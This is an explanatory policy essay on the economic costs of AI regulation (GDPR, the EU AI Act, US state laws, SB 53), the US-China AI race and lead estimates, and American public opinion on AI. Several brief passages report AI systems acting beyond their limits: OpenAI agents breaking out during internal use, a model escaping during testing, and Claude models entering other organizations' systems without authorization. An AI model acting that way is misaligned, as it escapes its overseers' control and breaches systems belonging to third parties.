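The review gives little support to the idea that rules increase the use of technology by making people trust it. It found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR increased trust, and that study concluded that the law hadn't. Martin and von Grafenstein add that people routinely use products from companies they say they distrust. The GDPR may have helped some companies in a different way, by forcing them to organize their data. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in machine learning,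 perhaps for this reason. But we can't infer much about ordinary companies from 11 rich ones.

A privacy law such as the GDPR probably burdens industry more than safety rules for frontier models would. It restricts the use of personal data, which many AI systems learn from, and it applies to everyone from hospitals to hobbyist app developers. Frontier safety rules apply to a few very rich companies and need not restrict anything they use to build models. CNIL also warns against generalizing from the GDPR studies, because most concern online advertising, the business that depends most on personal data.

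In one respect, however, evidence from the GDPR may understate the burden of AI rules. A company can launch a product under the GDPR without asking for permission. A law that required a license for each new model could keep a finished product off the market for months, and no study of the GDPR measures the effect of such a delay.

### What the EU's AI Act might cost

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding which students a university admits. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

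Critics often say that the law will cost European businesses €31 billion. The Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, produced that five-year estimate in 2021. It relied on a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies had done for the European Commission. The study estimated that compliance could add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Correcting for the first point alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still uses the larger figure.

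Ben Mueller, who wrote the €31 billion estimate, defended it by saying that it included the cost of a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for checking a product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting this cost would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI already have such a system. CEPS estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and that maintaining it costs another €71,400 a year. These costs might make a start-up with ten employees give up on the product, while a large manufacturer would hardly notice them.

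The Commission probably underestimated the cost to companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission originally expected a company to pay €10,000 at most and later admitted that several of its cost estimates might be too low.

The closest estimate of compliance costs for the most capable models comes from The Future Society, a group that wants stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the toughest draft then under negotiation, which required outside testing, documentation and a quality management system. It found that compliance would add between 0.07 and 1.34 percent to the investment needed to build a model, with the lowest share for the largest models. For GPT-4, which it valued as a €457 million investment, the added cost would be about €1 million. The estimate rests on several cautious assumptions,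 including San Francisco salaries for five extra employees and a failed first test that the company had to repeat.

The Future Society counted the testers' pay but not the time a company might lose to testing. It assumed that internal evaluation would take three months for the smaller models and more than five for the largest. A company may lose no time if it tests a model while engineers are still improving it. But if a finished model can't be released until the tests are over, five months of lost sales would cost far more than the testers' pay.

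### What Europe has postponed

Nobody can yet check these forecasts against experience, because the high-risk duties haven't begun. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply weren't ready, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices, according to the Council's announcement in *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

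The same law exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and reduces overlap with other product rules. It also bans AI that makes nude images of real people, so Europe is adding some AI rules while delaying others.

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that came from dropping a duty to ensure staff understand AI, and much of the rest from the delay. The Commission didn't carry out a full impact assessment, and the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the estimates simplistic and one-sided. Even if the estimates are right, the savings are tiny compared with what Europe would have to invest to catch up with America in AI. The delay didn't cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission doesn't plan to evaluate the AI Act as a whole until 2029, according to the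 European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

### Counting American state laws

In the United States, the argument is mainly about the number of laws. The White House says a "patchwork" of state rules threatens innovation, and David Sacks cited 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures as evidence of "fifty states going in fifty different directions".

States enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, or 12 percent, and 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies, according to Hayden (2026) in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies. Hayden also examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, also 12 percent, placed specific duties on AI developers, on organizations that use AI, or on both. Only 12 states had passed such laws. Many of the other laws funded training programs or banned deepfakes. The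 institute is a conservative group that wants states to remain free to protect children from chatbots, so it has a reason to make state laws look modest.

*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), from a consumer group that also opposes blocking state laws, reached a similar conclusion using a different count. It found that 219 of 1,065 AI bills had become law by August 2025, but only six of the new laws regulated private companies' use or development of AI in general. The totals differ because each database defines an AI bill differently.

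These counts show that 1,200 is a poor measure of the burden, but not that the burden is small. A single law in a large state can affect the whole country, as Andrew Ng fears, and neither group estimated what the laws cost. But overlapping laws can be fairly easy to follow. New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California generally gives them 15 days, so a company that meets New York's deadline will meet California's too. Colorado's law on AI that makes important decisions about people is stronger evidence of a burden. It placed duties on both developers and users, and the state's governor wanted it rewritten so that it wouldn't hamper new technology. Legislators couldn't agree on how to rewrite it, and in 2025 they delayed enforcement until the end of June 2026.

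### California's SB 53 in its first year

California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the framework must also cover models a company uses only internally.

Developers show no obvious sign of having slowed down because of SB 53. In September OpenAI was training a stronger model and Anthropic was preparing its share offering. Anthropic did withdraw its latest models in June, but because of federal export controls, not SB 53. Still, investment in AI was growing so fast that it could have hidden a modest effect, and economists have no similar frontier developers outside the law's reach to compare these with.

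The law may cost little partly because it requires little. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks with what each company said about its changes, and finds that outsiders often have trouble telling what a company has revised. SB 53 requires companies to publish the new version of a framework, but that doesn't necessarily make the changes easy to find. Requiring companies to explain each change clearly would be more useful to the public and wouldn't take much more work.

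### Other reasons Europe is behind

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, that people blame regulation for problems with other causes. Europe has no giant technology companies to match America's, she said, mainly for four reasons:

- Europe's market is divided among many languages and national laws, so a start-up can't grow across the continent as easily as an American one can grow across the United States.
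- Its capital markets are shallow. European companies rely more on bank loans, which suit a business that owns buildings or machines better than one that owns software.
- Bankruptcy has been harsher in many European countries, where a failed founder could spend years repaying old debts. Founders who expect this take fewer risks.
- America attracts more talented people from abroad, and immigrants founded or co-founded more than half of its start-ups worth over $1 billion.

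Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR applied, which supports her argument. Some critics of European regulation agree with much of her diagnosis. ECIPE, a free-market think tank in Brussels, imagines a French start-up that wants to sell AI legal services in Germany. After complying with the GDPR and the AI Act, the start-up would still face Germany's own rules on who may provide legal services. Bruegel (2026), another Brussels think tank, also argues that Europe needs more than simpler digital laws to become competitive.

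The best reply to Bradford is that regulation contributes to the problems on her list. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU, according to Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy. So many laws and regulators divide the market further. The studies of venture deals suggest that the GDPR also made capital scarcer. The EU had a data protection law from 1995, which complicates her argument about timing. Even if regulation didn't cause the original gap, it could still widen the gap in AI.

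Some of the evidence for this reply is weak. Silicon Continent also cites a finding that European companies stored 26 percent less data than American ones two years after the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein reject it as a measure of the law's effect, partly because the largest drop was among manufacturers, which have less reason to worry about personal data than software companies do. Bradford's causes probably explain most of Europe's lag, since they are older and affect every kind of start-up. But a company already short of money has more trouble paying for compliance, so the same law may do more harm in Europe than in the United States.

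### Late launches in smaller markets

A small country faces a problem that the United States doesn't, because foreign companies can launch elsewhere first. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many companies choose where to launch based on the market's size and how easy its rules are to meet. In *AI Regulation in Canada* (2026), he concludes that rules found only in Canada would delay products there. He bases this on more than 30 years of negotiating contracts rather than on data, and he practices at a large firm that advises businesses on technology law.

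Some well-known delays fit his account. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, it left out the EU and Canada. Europeans got it that July, after Google had answered questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, but Canadians waited until February 2024. Canada had no AI law at the time, but it did have a new law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers. Google fought that law for much of 2023, though it didn't give it as the reason for holding Bard back. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after its US launch, citing uncertainty about European rules.

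These delays lasted months and affected the use of AI much more than its development. They also came from laws on privacy, competition or news, so they are weak evidence about the effects of safety rules. Sookman proposes that Canada adopt rules that companies already have to meet elsewhere, such as SB 53, California's law on frontier models. A small country that copied SB 53 would give a developer little reason to stay away.

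Canada's experience also provides some support for Bradford. Sookman says the country helped lay the foundations of modern AI but has struggled to keep its researchers, attract enough capital and build leading companies. It has struggled without any federal law specific to AI, so avoiding regulation isn't enough to create a strong industry.

### The cost of not knowing

Complying with a rule costs companies money. Uncertainty about what the rule will be or what it means also costs them money when it leads them to delay, hire lawyers or avoid a market. Critics who say alarm frightens away investment are often talking about this uncertainty, which public debate can create even if no law follows.

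The GDPR offers one way to compare the effect of a rule with the effect of waiting for it, because companies knew what the law said for two years before they had to obey it. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects on investment in that period than after enforcement began, although deals for consumer businesses had already fallen. This suggests that the rule itself did more harm than the wait. But those companies had a finished text to prepare for, whereas companies listening to politicians argue about AI don't know whether there will be a law at all.

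Six years after the law took effect, about 80 percent of the German companies in Bitkom's survey still named legal uncertainty as a key problem. Martin and von Grafenstein, who co-wrote the 2026 review, disagree about what to do. Martin, who studies innovation, wants to loosen the law's requirements. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks much of the trouble comes from companies and regulators reading the law more strictly than its wording requires, and would rather make it clearer. The Commission reports that businesses often ask for clarity more than for changes to the rules. If von Grafenstein is right, some of the measured harm comes from bad drafting and could be avoided without weakening protection.

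There is much less evidence about the effect of debate alone. Sookman says that negotiations over AI contracts slowed, and sometimes stopped, while Canada was considering its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, because the parties couldn't agree on who should bear the risk. The government introduced the bill in June 2022, and it died in January 2025. In 2016 the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis measured uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles that mentioned it. They found that when uncertainty rose, American companies more exposed to government decisions invested less and hired fewer people. Their study covered industries such as defense and health care, and nobody seems to have done the same for AI. California's SB 1047 would be a good test, because investors spent months expecting the safety bill to become law before the governor vetoed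 it.

Even if uncertainty about regulation is expensive, that isn't clearly a reason to stop warning about AI. A settled law would also end the uncertainty, as would a settled decision not to have one. Postponing a law prolongs the uncertainty. For example, the EU's institutions agreed to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems only in May 2026, less than three months before they were due to begin, so careful companies had probably already spent money preparing for the original date.

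### Disclosure, licensing and rules on use

The evidence suggests that light disclosure duties cost frontier developers very little. The Future Society estimated that much heavier duties would cost around 1 percent of the investment in a model, or less. That is one advocacy group's forecast, but even if the true cost were five times higher, disclosure would not be a serious burden for companies of this size. The first year of SB 53 is consistent with the forecast, though it can't confirm it.

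Economists don't yet have an AI licensing system to study. Medical devices are a possible comparison, since companies in the United States can't sell a high-risk device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 2017 Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months longer than the next one. The wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it fell considerably once the FDA published clear guidelines. A frontier AI developer would often be in that first company's position. Seven months is a long time in AI, and a country that required licenses would need clear tests and enough skilled examiners to avoid such a delay. How much a delay would harm the country's competitiveness depends on how close other countries are behind it and whether their developers face delays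 too.

The evidence of harm is strongest for broad rules on use. The GDPR reduced investment in start-ups and probably discouraged some new products, and small companies bore most of the cost. The AI Act's high-risk duties also cover many industries and require a lot of documentation, so they could have similar effects when they begin in December 2027. This is a problem for Ng and Sookman's proposal that governments regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. Ng's example, a law against fraud, is narrow, but a general law on use affects far more businesses than a disclosure rule for a few frontier developers.

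## Whether there is a race that caution could lose

A seven-month delay from licensing would matter a lot if a Chinese rival were six months behind, and much less if it were two years behind or building something else. People who say that caution would make the United States lose its lead assume that both countries have the same goal, that the American lead is narrow, and that China won't hold itself back. Each assumption is partly right. Chinese companies want to build human-level AI, but their government's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Estimates from 2026 put Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind. Beijing makes companies pass a check before they offer AI products to the public, but it hasn't agreed to slow development.

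### What winning would mean

Transformer reports that under President Biden, many American policymakers came to believe that human-level AI, or AGI, was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that no rival could reverse. The reasoning is that AGI could do AI research, so the leader's models would improve faster than anyone else's. A lead of a few months would then grow, and the leader could use it to develop better weapons or speed up its economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.

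Others think countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. David Sacks, for example, said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". This view has some historical support. In a 2024 book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the United States overtook Britain a century ago because it spread machinery and engineering skills throughout its economy, even though Germany led in some of the most advanced industries.

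An article from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research institute at Stanford University, warns against slowing down by citing nineteenth-century China. It says China resisted railroads and factories for fear of social upheaval, and lost wars and territory as a result. But the railroad was a British invention that China could have bought. China suffered because it was slow to use the technology, so the example supports Ding's view better than the belief that the first to build AGI wins everything.

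The disagreement matters because the two views imply that different kinds of caution do the most harm. If the first country to reach AGI dominates the rest, a pause in training could be disastrous, while a hospital's reluctance to buy AI hardly matters. If wide use decides the contest, a few months of testing for frontier models does little harm, and public distrust does much more. Mike Johnson's objection to a moratorium fits the first view, and Jensen Huang's complaint about frightened workers and companies fits the second. Someone who makes both complaints needs to explain which of the two races they mean.

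### What Beijing and Chinese companies are aiming for

China's State Council issued its AI+ Initiative in August 2025. According to Transformer, it is the country's most comprehensive AI strategy and contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The government wants AI used across industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The initiative's main targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices, which is meant to reach more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does include a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but as one aim among many. The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous.

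Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Communist Party's attitude as instrumental, with officials asking what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals in the next five years. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would presumably require.

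Chinese company heads are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said since at least 2024 that his goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI now seemed certain and would be only a step toward superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Wu sells cloud computing, so he has the same reason as his American counterparts to predict an immense future for AI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, argues that real AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world.

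### Whether the race is a "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that Americans have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto the Chinese government, which has other priorities, and that they could start a real race by acting on that mistake. Transformer's article, which one of his co-authors wrote, presents much of the evidence: the official plans, the lack of a state AGI project, and Chinese companies' much smaller budgets.

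There is a good case against him. A government can pursue wide use of AI in public and a more dramatic goal in secret, and the Communist Party would be unlikely to announce a plan for military dominance. Even the published documents aren't purely economic. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the 2017 plan's aim of integrating AI with "the economy, society and national defence" and of raising "comprehensive national power". Plans also go out of date quickly. The State Council wrote the AI+ Initiative a year before the July attack on Hugging Face, and officials who see what the newest models can do may change their minds faster than they revise a five-year plan.

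More importantly, there can be a race even if the Chinese government doesn't want one. If Alibaba and DeepSeek are trying to build AGI and come close, Beijing can take control of the result, whatever it planned in 2025. American officials therefore have reason to worry about what Chinese companies will soon be able to do, even if Sheehan is entirely right about the Party's intentions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique is strongest against the claim that China is already running a state project to reach AGI first, for which there is little public evidence. It is weaker against the claim that the US and China compete, since their companies plainly do. The difference affects policy because a government racing to AGI would probably refuse to slow down if it thought it could win, whereas one that mainly wants productive factories and hospitals might accept limits on frontier models that don't affect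 ordinary products.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In 2026 the gap seems to have narrowed and then perhaps widened. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In late November, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models by distillation.

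Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones depend on the method of comparison. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains that the lag looks shorter if the Chinese model is compared with the American model that scored just above it, and longer if it is compared with the one just below. The blogger prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. A difference of two or three months between two published estimates may therefore come only from the choice of method.

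Estimates in percentages make the lead look much smaller. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's early in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily, a state-run newspaper, put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

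A small gap in average scores can hide a large difference in ability, because two models that both answer the easy questions will have similar averages. In July, British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. This result is more relevant to national security than a 3 percent gap in general performance, because hacking is one of the abilities that most worry governments.

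All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models that they haven't released, according to the Axios report of 24 November, so the American lead in development is probably longer than the public scores suggest. (Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less computing power to build them with.)

American companies also have much more money. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing the Stanford report, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, more than five times what Alibaba promised to spend over three years. For 2024, Stanford counted $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, though that comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. Computing power is perhaps a better guide, and Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the American share at 74 percent of the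 world's total.

The American lead is less secure in business use. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks the company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the American price. Chinese developers had to become efficient because they had fewer good chips. A business that finds a Chinese model good enough has little reason to pay five times as much for an American one, even if the American model is seven months ahead.

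### How much of the lead testing would use up

Whether a few rounds of testing would use up a lead of several months depends on whether developers stop work while they test. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are 30 weeks ahead, or about seven months, and that they take 17 weeks to build each new generation of models and six weeks to test it. Suppose also that Chinese developers keep up their old pace and do no comparable testing.

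If American developers wait for the tests to finish before they start on the next generation, they lose another six weeks with each generation, and after *n* generations their lead is 30 − 6*n* weeks. If they build the next model while they test the current one, every release comes out six weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow.

| Generations released | Lead if development waits for testing | Lead if development continues during testing |
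|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 1 | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 3 | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 5 | none | 24 weeks |

With these assumed figures, testing that holds up development would use up the lead in five generations, or 115 weeks. Testing alongside development would shorten the lead in released products by a fifth and leave the lead in development unchanged. In Ariel Stern's study, the first medical device of a new type took 7.2 months longer to approve than the next. If licensing delayed each AI release by that long, the lead in released products would disappear with the first release.

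Developers normally work on the next model while testing the current one, so the right-hand column is more realistic for a simple testing rule. But it becomes less realistic as AI does more of the research, because each new model then also helps build the next. If the company can't use the new model until the tests are over, development slows. If it can, an untested model is already in use inside the company, which is where OpenAI's agents were when they broke out in July. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would therefore slow development more than ordinary testing does, although companies could still do other research in the meantime.

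The example also assumes that the pace of Chinese development doesn't depend on what the Americans do. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using distillation since 2024 to extract "capabilities worth billions" from American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, delaying an American release would also delay some Chinese models, because their developers would have to wait for the output they copy. A country that believes its rival depends on copying therefore has less reason to fear that slowing down would lose its lead.

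### The rules China already has

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company tests its model with thousands of questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those on forbidden subjects. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States has no national equivalent of any of these rules.

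The main purpose of China's AI rules is political control. The forbidden subjects include anything that might undermine the state, but a model that could help a hacker can still pass. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered a model that escaped during internal testing. In 2025, Chinese authorities listed loss of human control among the dangers of AI in a nonbinding safety framework. The rules show that Beijing is willing to make companies wait for approval, but not that it would limit how fast those companies improve their models.

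On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that companies have already published, and exporters of open-source models would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry issues a final list, companies have to register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

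These controls could slow the spread of Chinese AI abroad, but they would not slow its development at home. Like American chip controls, they treat AI as too valuable to let a rival have freely, which is some evidence against the idea that only Americans think in terms of a race.

### How China answered Amodei

Chinese ministries had called Amodei's September essay fearmongering and evidence of American hegemony. State media criticized it at greater length. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article for the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, who complained that Washington was pushing safety aside to contain China. Xin said governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said the United States could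 not constrain China's progress.

The article acknowledges the danger. Chen describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. One expert argued that no winner could escape such risks, which is close to what Amodei says. The disagreement is over his plan to keep the American lead while slowing down, which from Beijing looks like an offer for China to stay behind. A state newspaper has its own reasons to prefer this argument, which blames Washington alone for the lack of cooperation.

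### What came of AI in the Trump and Xi talks

Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Xi Jinping visited Washington. Both presidents rejected American technology companies' calls to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi nevertheless said AI must develop under human control. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. China confirmed the plan in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree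 to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This widened a promise that Xi and President Biden had made in 2024 about nuclear weapons alone. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies still needed to keep their lead because that lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese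 models.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling chips to China, had by then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

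None of these agreements limits the pace of development, but they weaken the claim that China will accept no restraint. Both governments will discuss accidents and keep humans in military decisions while they compete. So far, neither has asked the other to slow down.

### How talk of a race can start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talking about an AI race could create one. American leaders who think China is racing toward dominance spend more on AI and try to keep chips from China. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they spend more and build their own chips. American leaders then point to the Chinese spending as proof that they were right. Each side may be acting only in self-defense, but neither can easily tell this from the other's behavior.

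Parts of this have happened. American chip controls gave Huawei a protected market, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own chip industry. Talk of a race also weakens people in China who want more caution. The China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line refers to a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Warnings about catastrophe don't have this effect by themselves, but warnings about China may, and Amodei's essays combine the two.

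The "missile gap" was a mistaken belief that helped drive both sides to build more missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, kept building anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built in response, and by about 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the Americans. The Soviet buildup also had other causes, including the humiliation of withdrawing from Cuba in 1962.

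Still, American rhetoric can't explain everything China does. In 2015 the Chinese government set out to make the country self-sufficient in chips, and in 2017 it set out to lead the world in AI, well before the US export controls of 2022. Chinese companies such as Alibaba would also still want to outcompete Google if American politicians stopped talking about a race.

### Why a country might be unable to slow down alone

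A race that began with a misunderstanding can be hard to leave. Suppose the American and Chinese governments can each either slow AI development or continue at full speed. If both think winning is worth almost any risk, each is better off at full speed whatever the other does, so they race even though both would prefer to slow down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's position is close to this, because someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sees nothing to gain from slowing down.

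If both governments instead believe that hurried AI might escape human control, winning is worth much less to them. Each would then slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Here, doubt about each other keeps both sides racing, so an agreement with reliable checks could end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also has to punish whoever breaks it.

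It is difficult to check reliably whether a country has slowed its AI development. Satellites can photograph a data center, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. An American slowdown also wouldn't restrain companies in other countries or stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded. Each government might suspect the other of using a slowdown to catch up in secret.

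These games leave out the American lead, part of which Amodei would use for safety. In the example above, American developers could spend a single period of 12 weeks on extra safety work and still be 18 weeks ahead. They can do this only if they know roughly how long their lead is, and the published estimates for 2026 range from four to nine months, so a government can safely plan on only four.

However, AI teams that know more about each other's progress can take greater risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford and Berkeley research institutes, found this in 2013 using a mathematical model of an AI race, in which a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions. The new channel between Washington and Beijing may avoid this problem if the two governments use it to report accidents, since each would learn more about the danger than about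 who is ahead.

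## How public views have changed

Critics of alarm say that frightened people distrust AI, avoid it and vote for heavy rules. Americans have grown more worried about AI since 2021, and large majorities want rules. But in the best-known American survey series, nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Since then, young people and Democrats have become more worried, while Republicans and people aged 50 to 64 have become less worried.

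### Six years of American opinion

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the full series:

| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
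| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

In 2021 concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by June 2026 by nearly six to one. A change in the question's wording may explain a little of this. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", after telling people that these learn tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. That sounds tamer than the later wording, "artificial intelligence (AI)". But the answers hardly changed from 2021 to 2022. The 14-point jump in concern came a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement on extinction. A yearly poll can't separate the effects of two events so close together.

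The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, because changes in different age groups canceled out. The share rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Expected job losses may partly explain the rise, since 73 percent of the youngest group now think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Pew surveyed 3,488 people from 22 to 28 June 2026, so the results don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face or the public quarrel in September.

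Pew's respondents are a *probability sample*, people chosen at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. Many other pollsters use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. These pollsters adjust the results to match the population by age, education and so on, but this can't correct for people who click through the questions without reading them. Roser gives an extreme example, an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its panel, 3 percent agreed.

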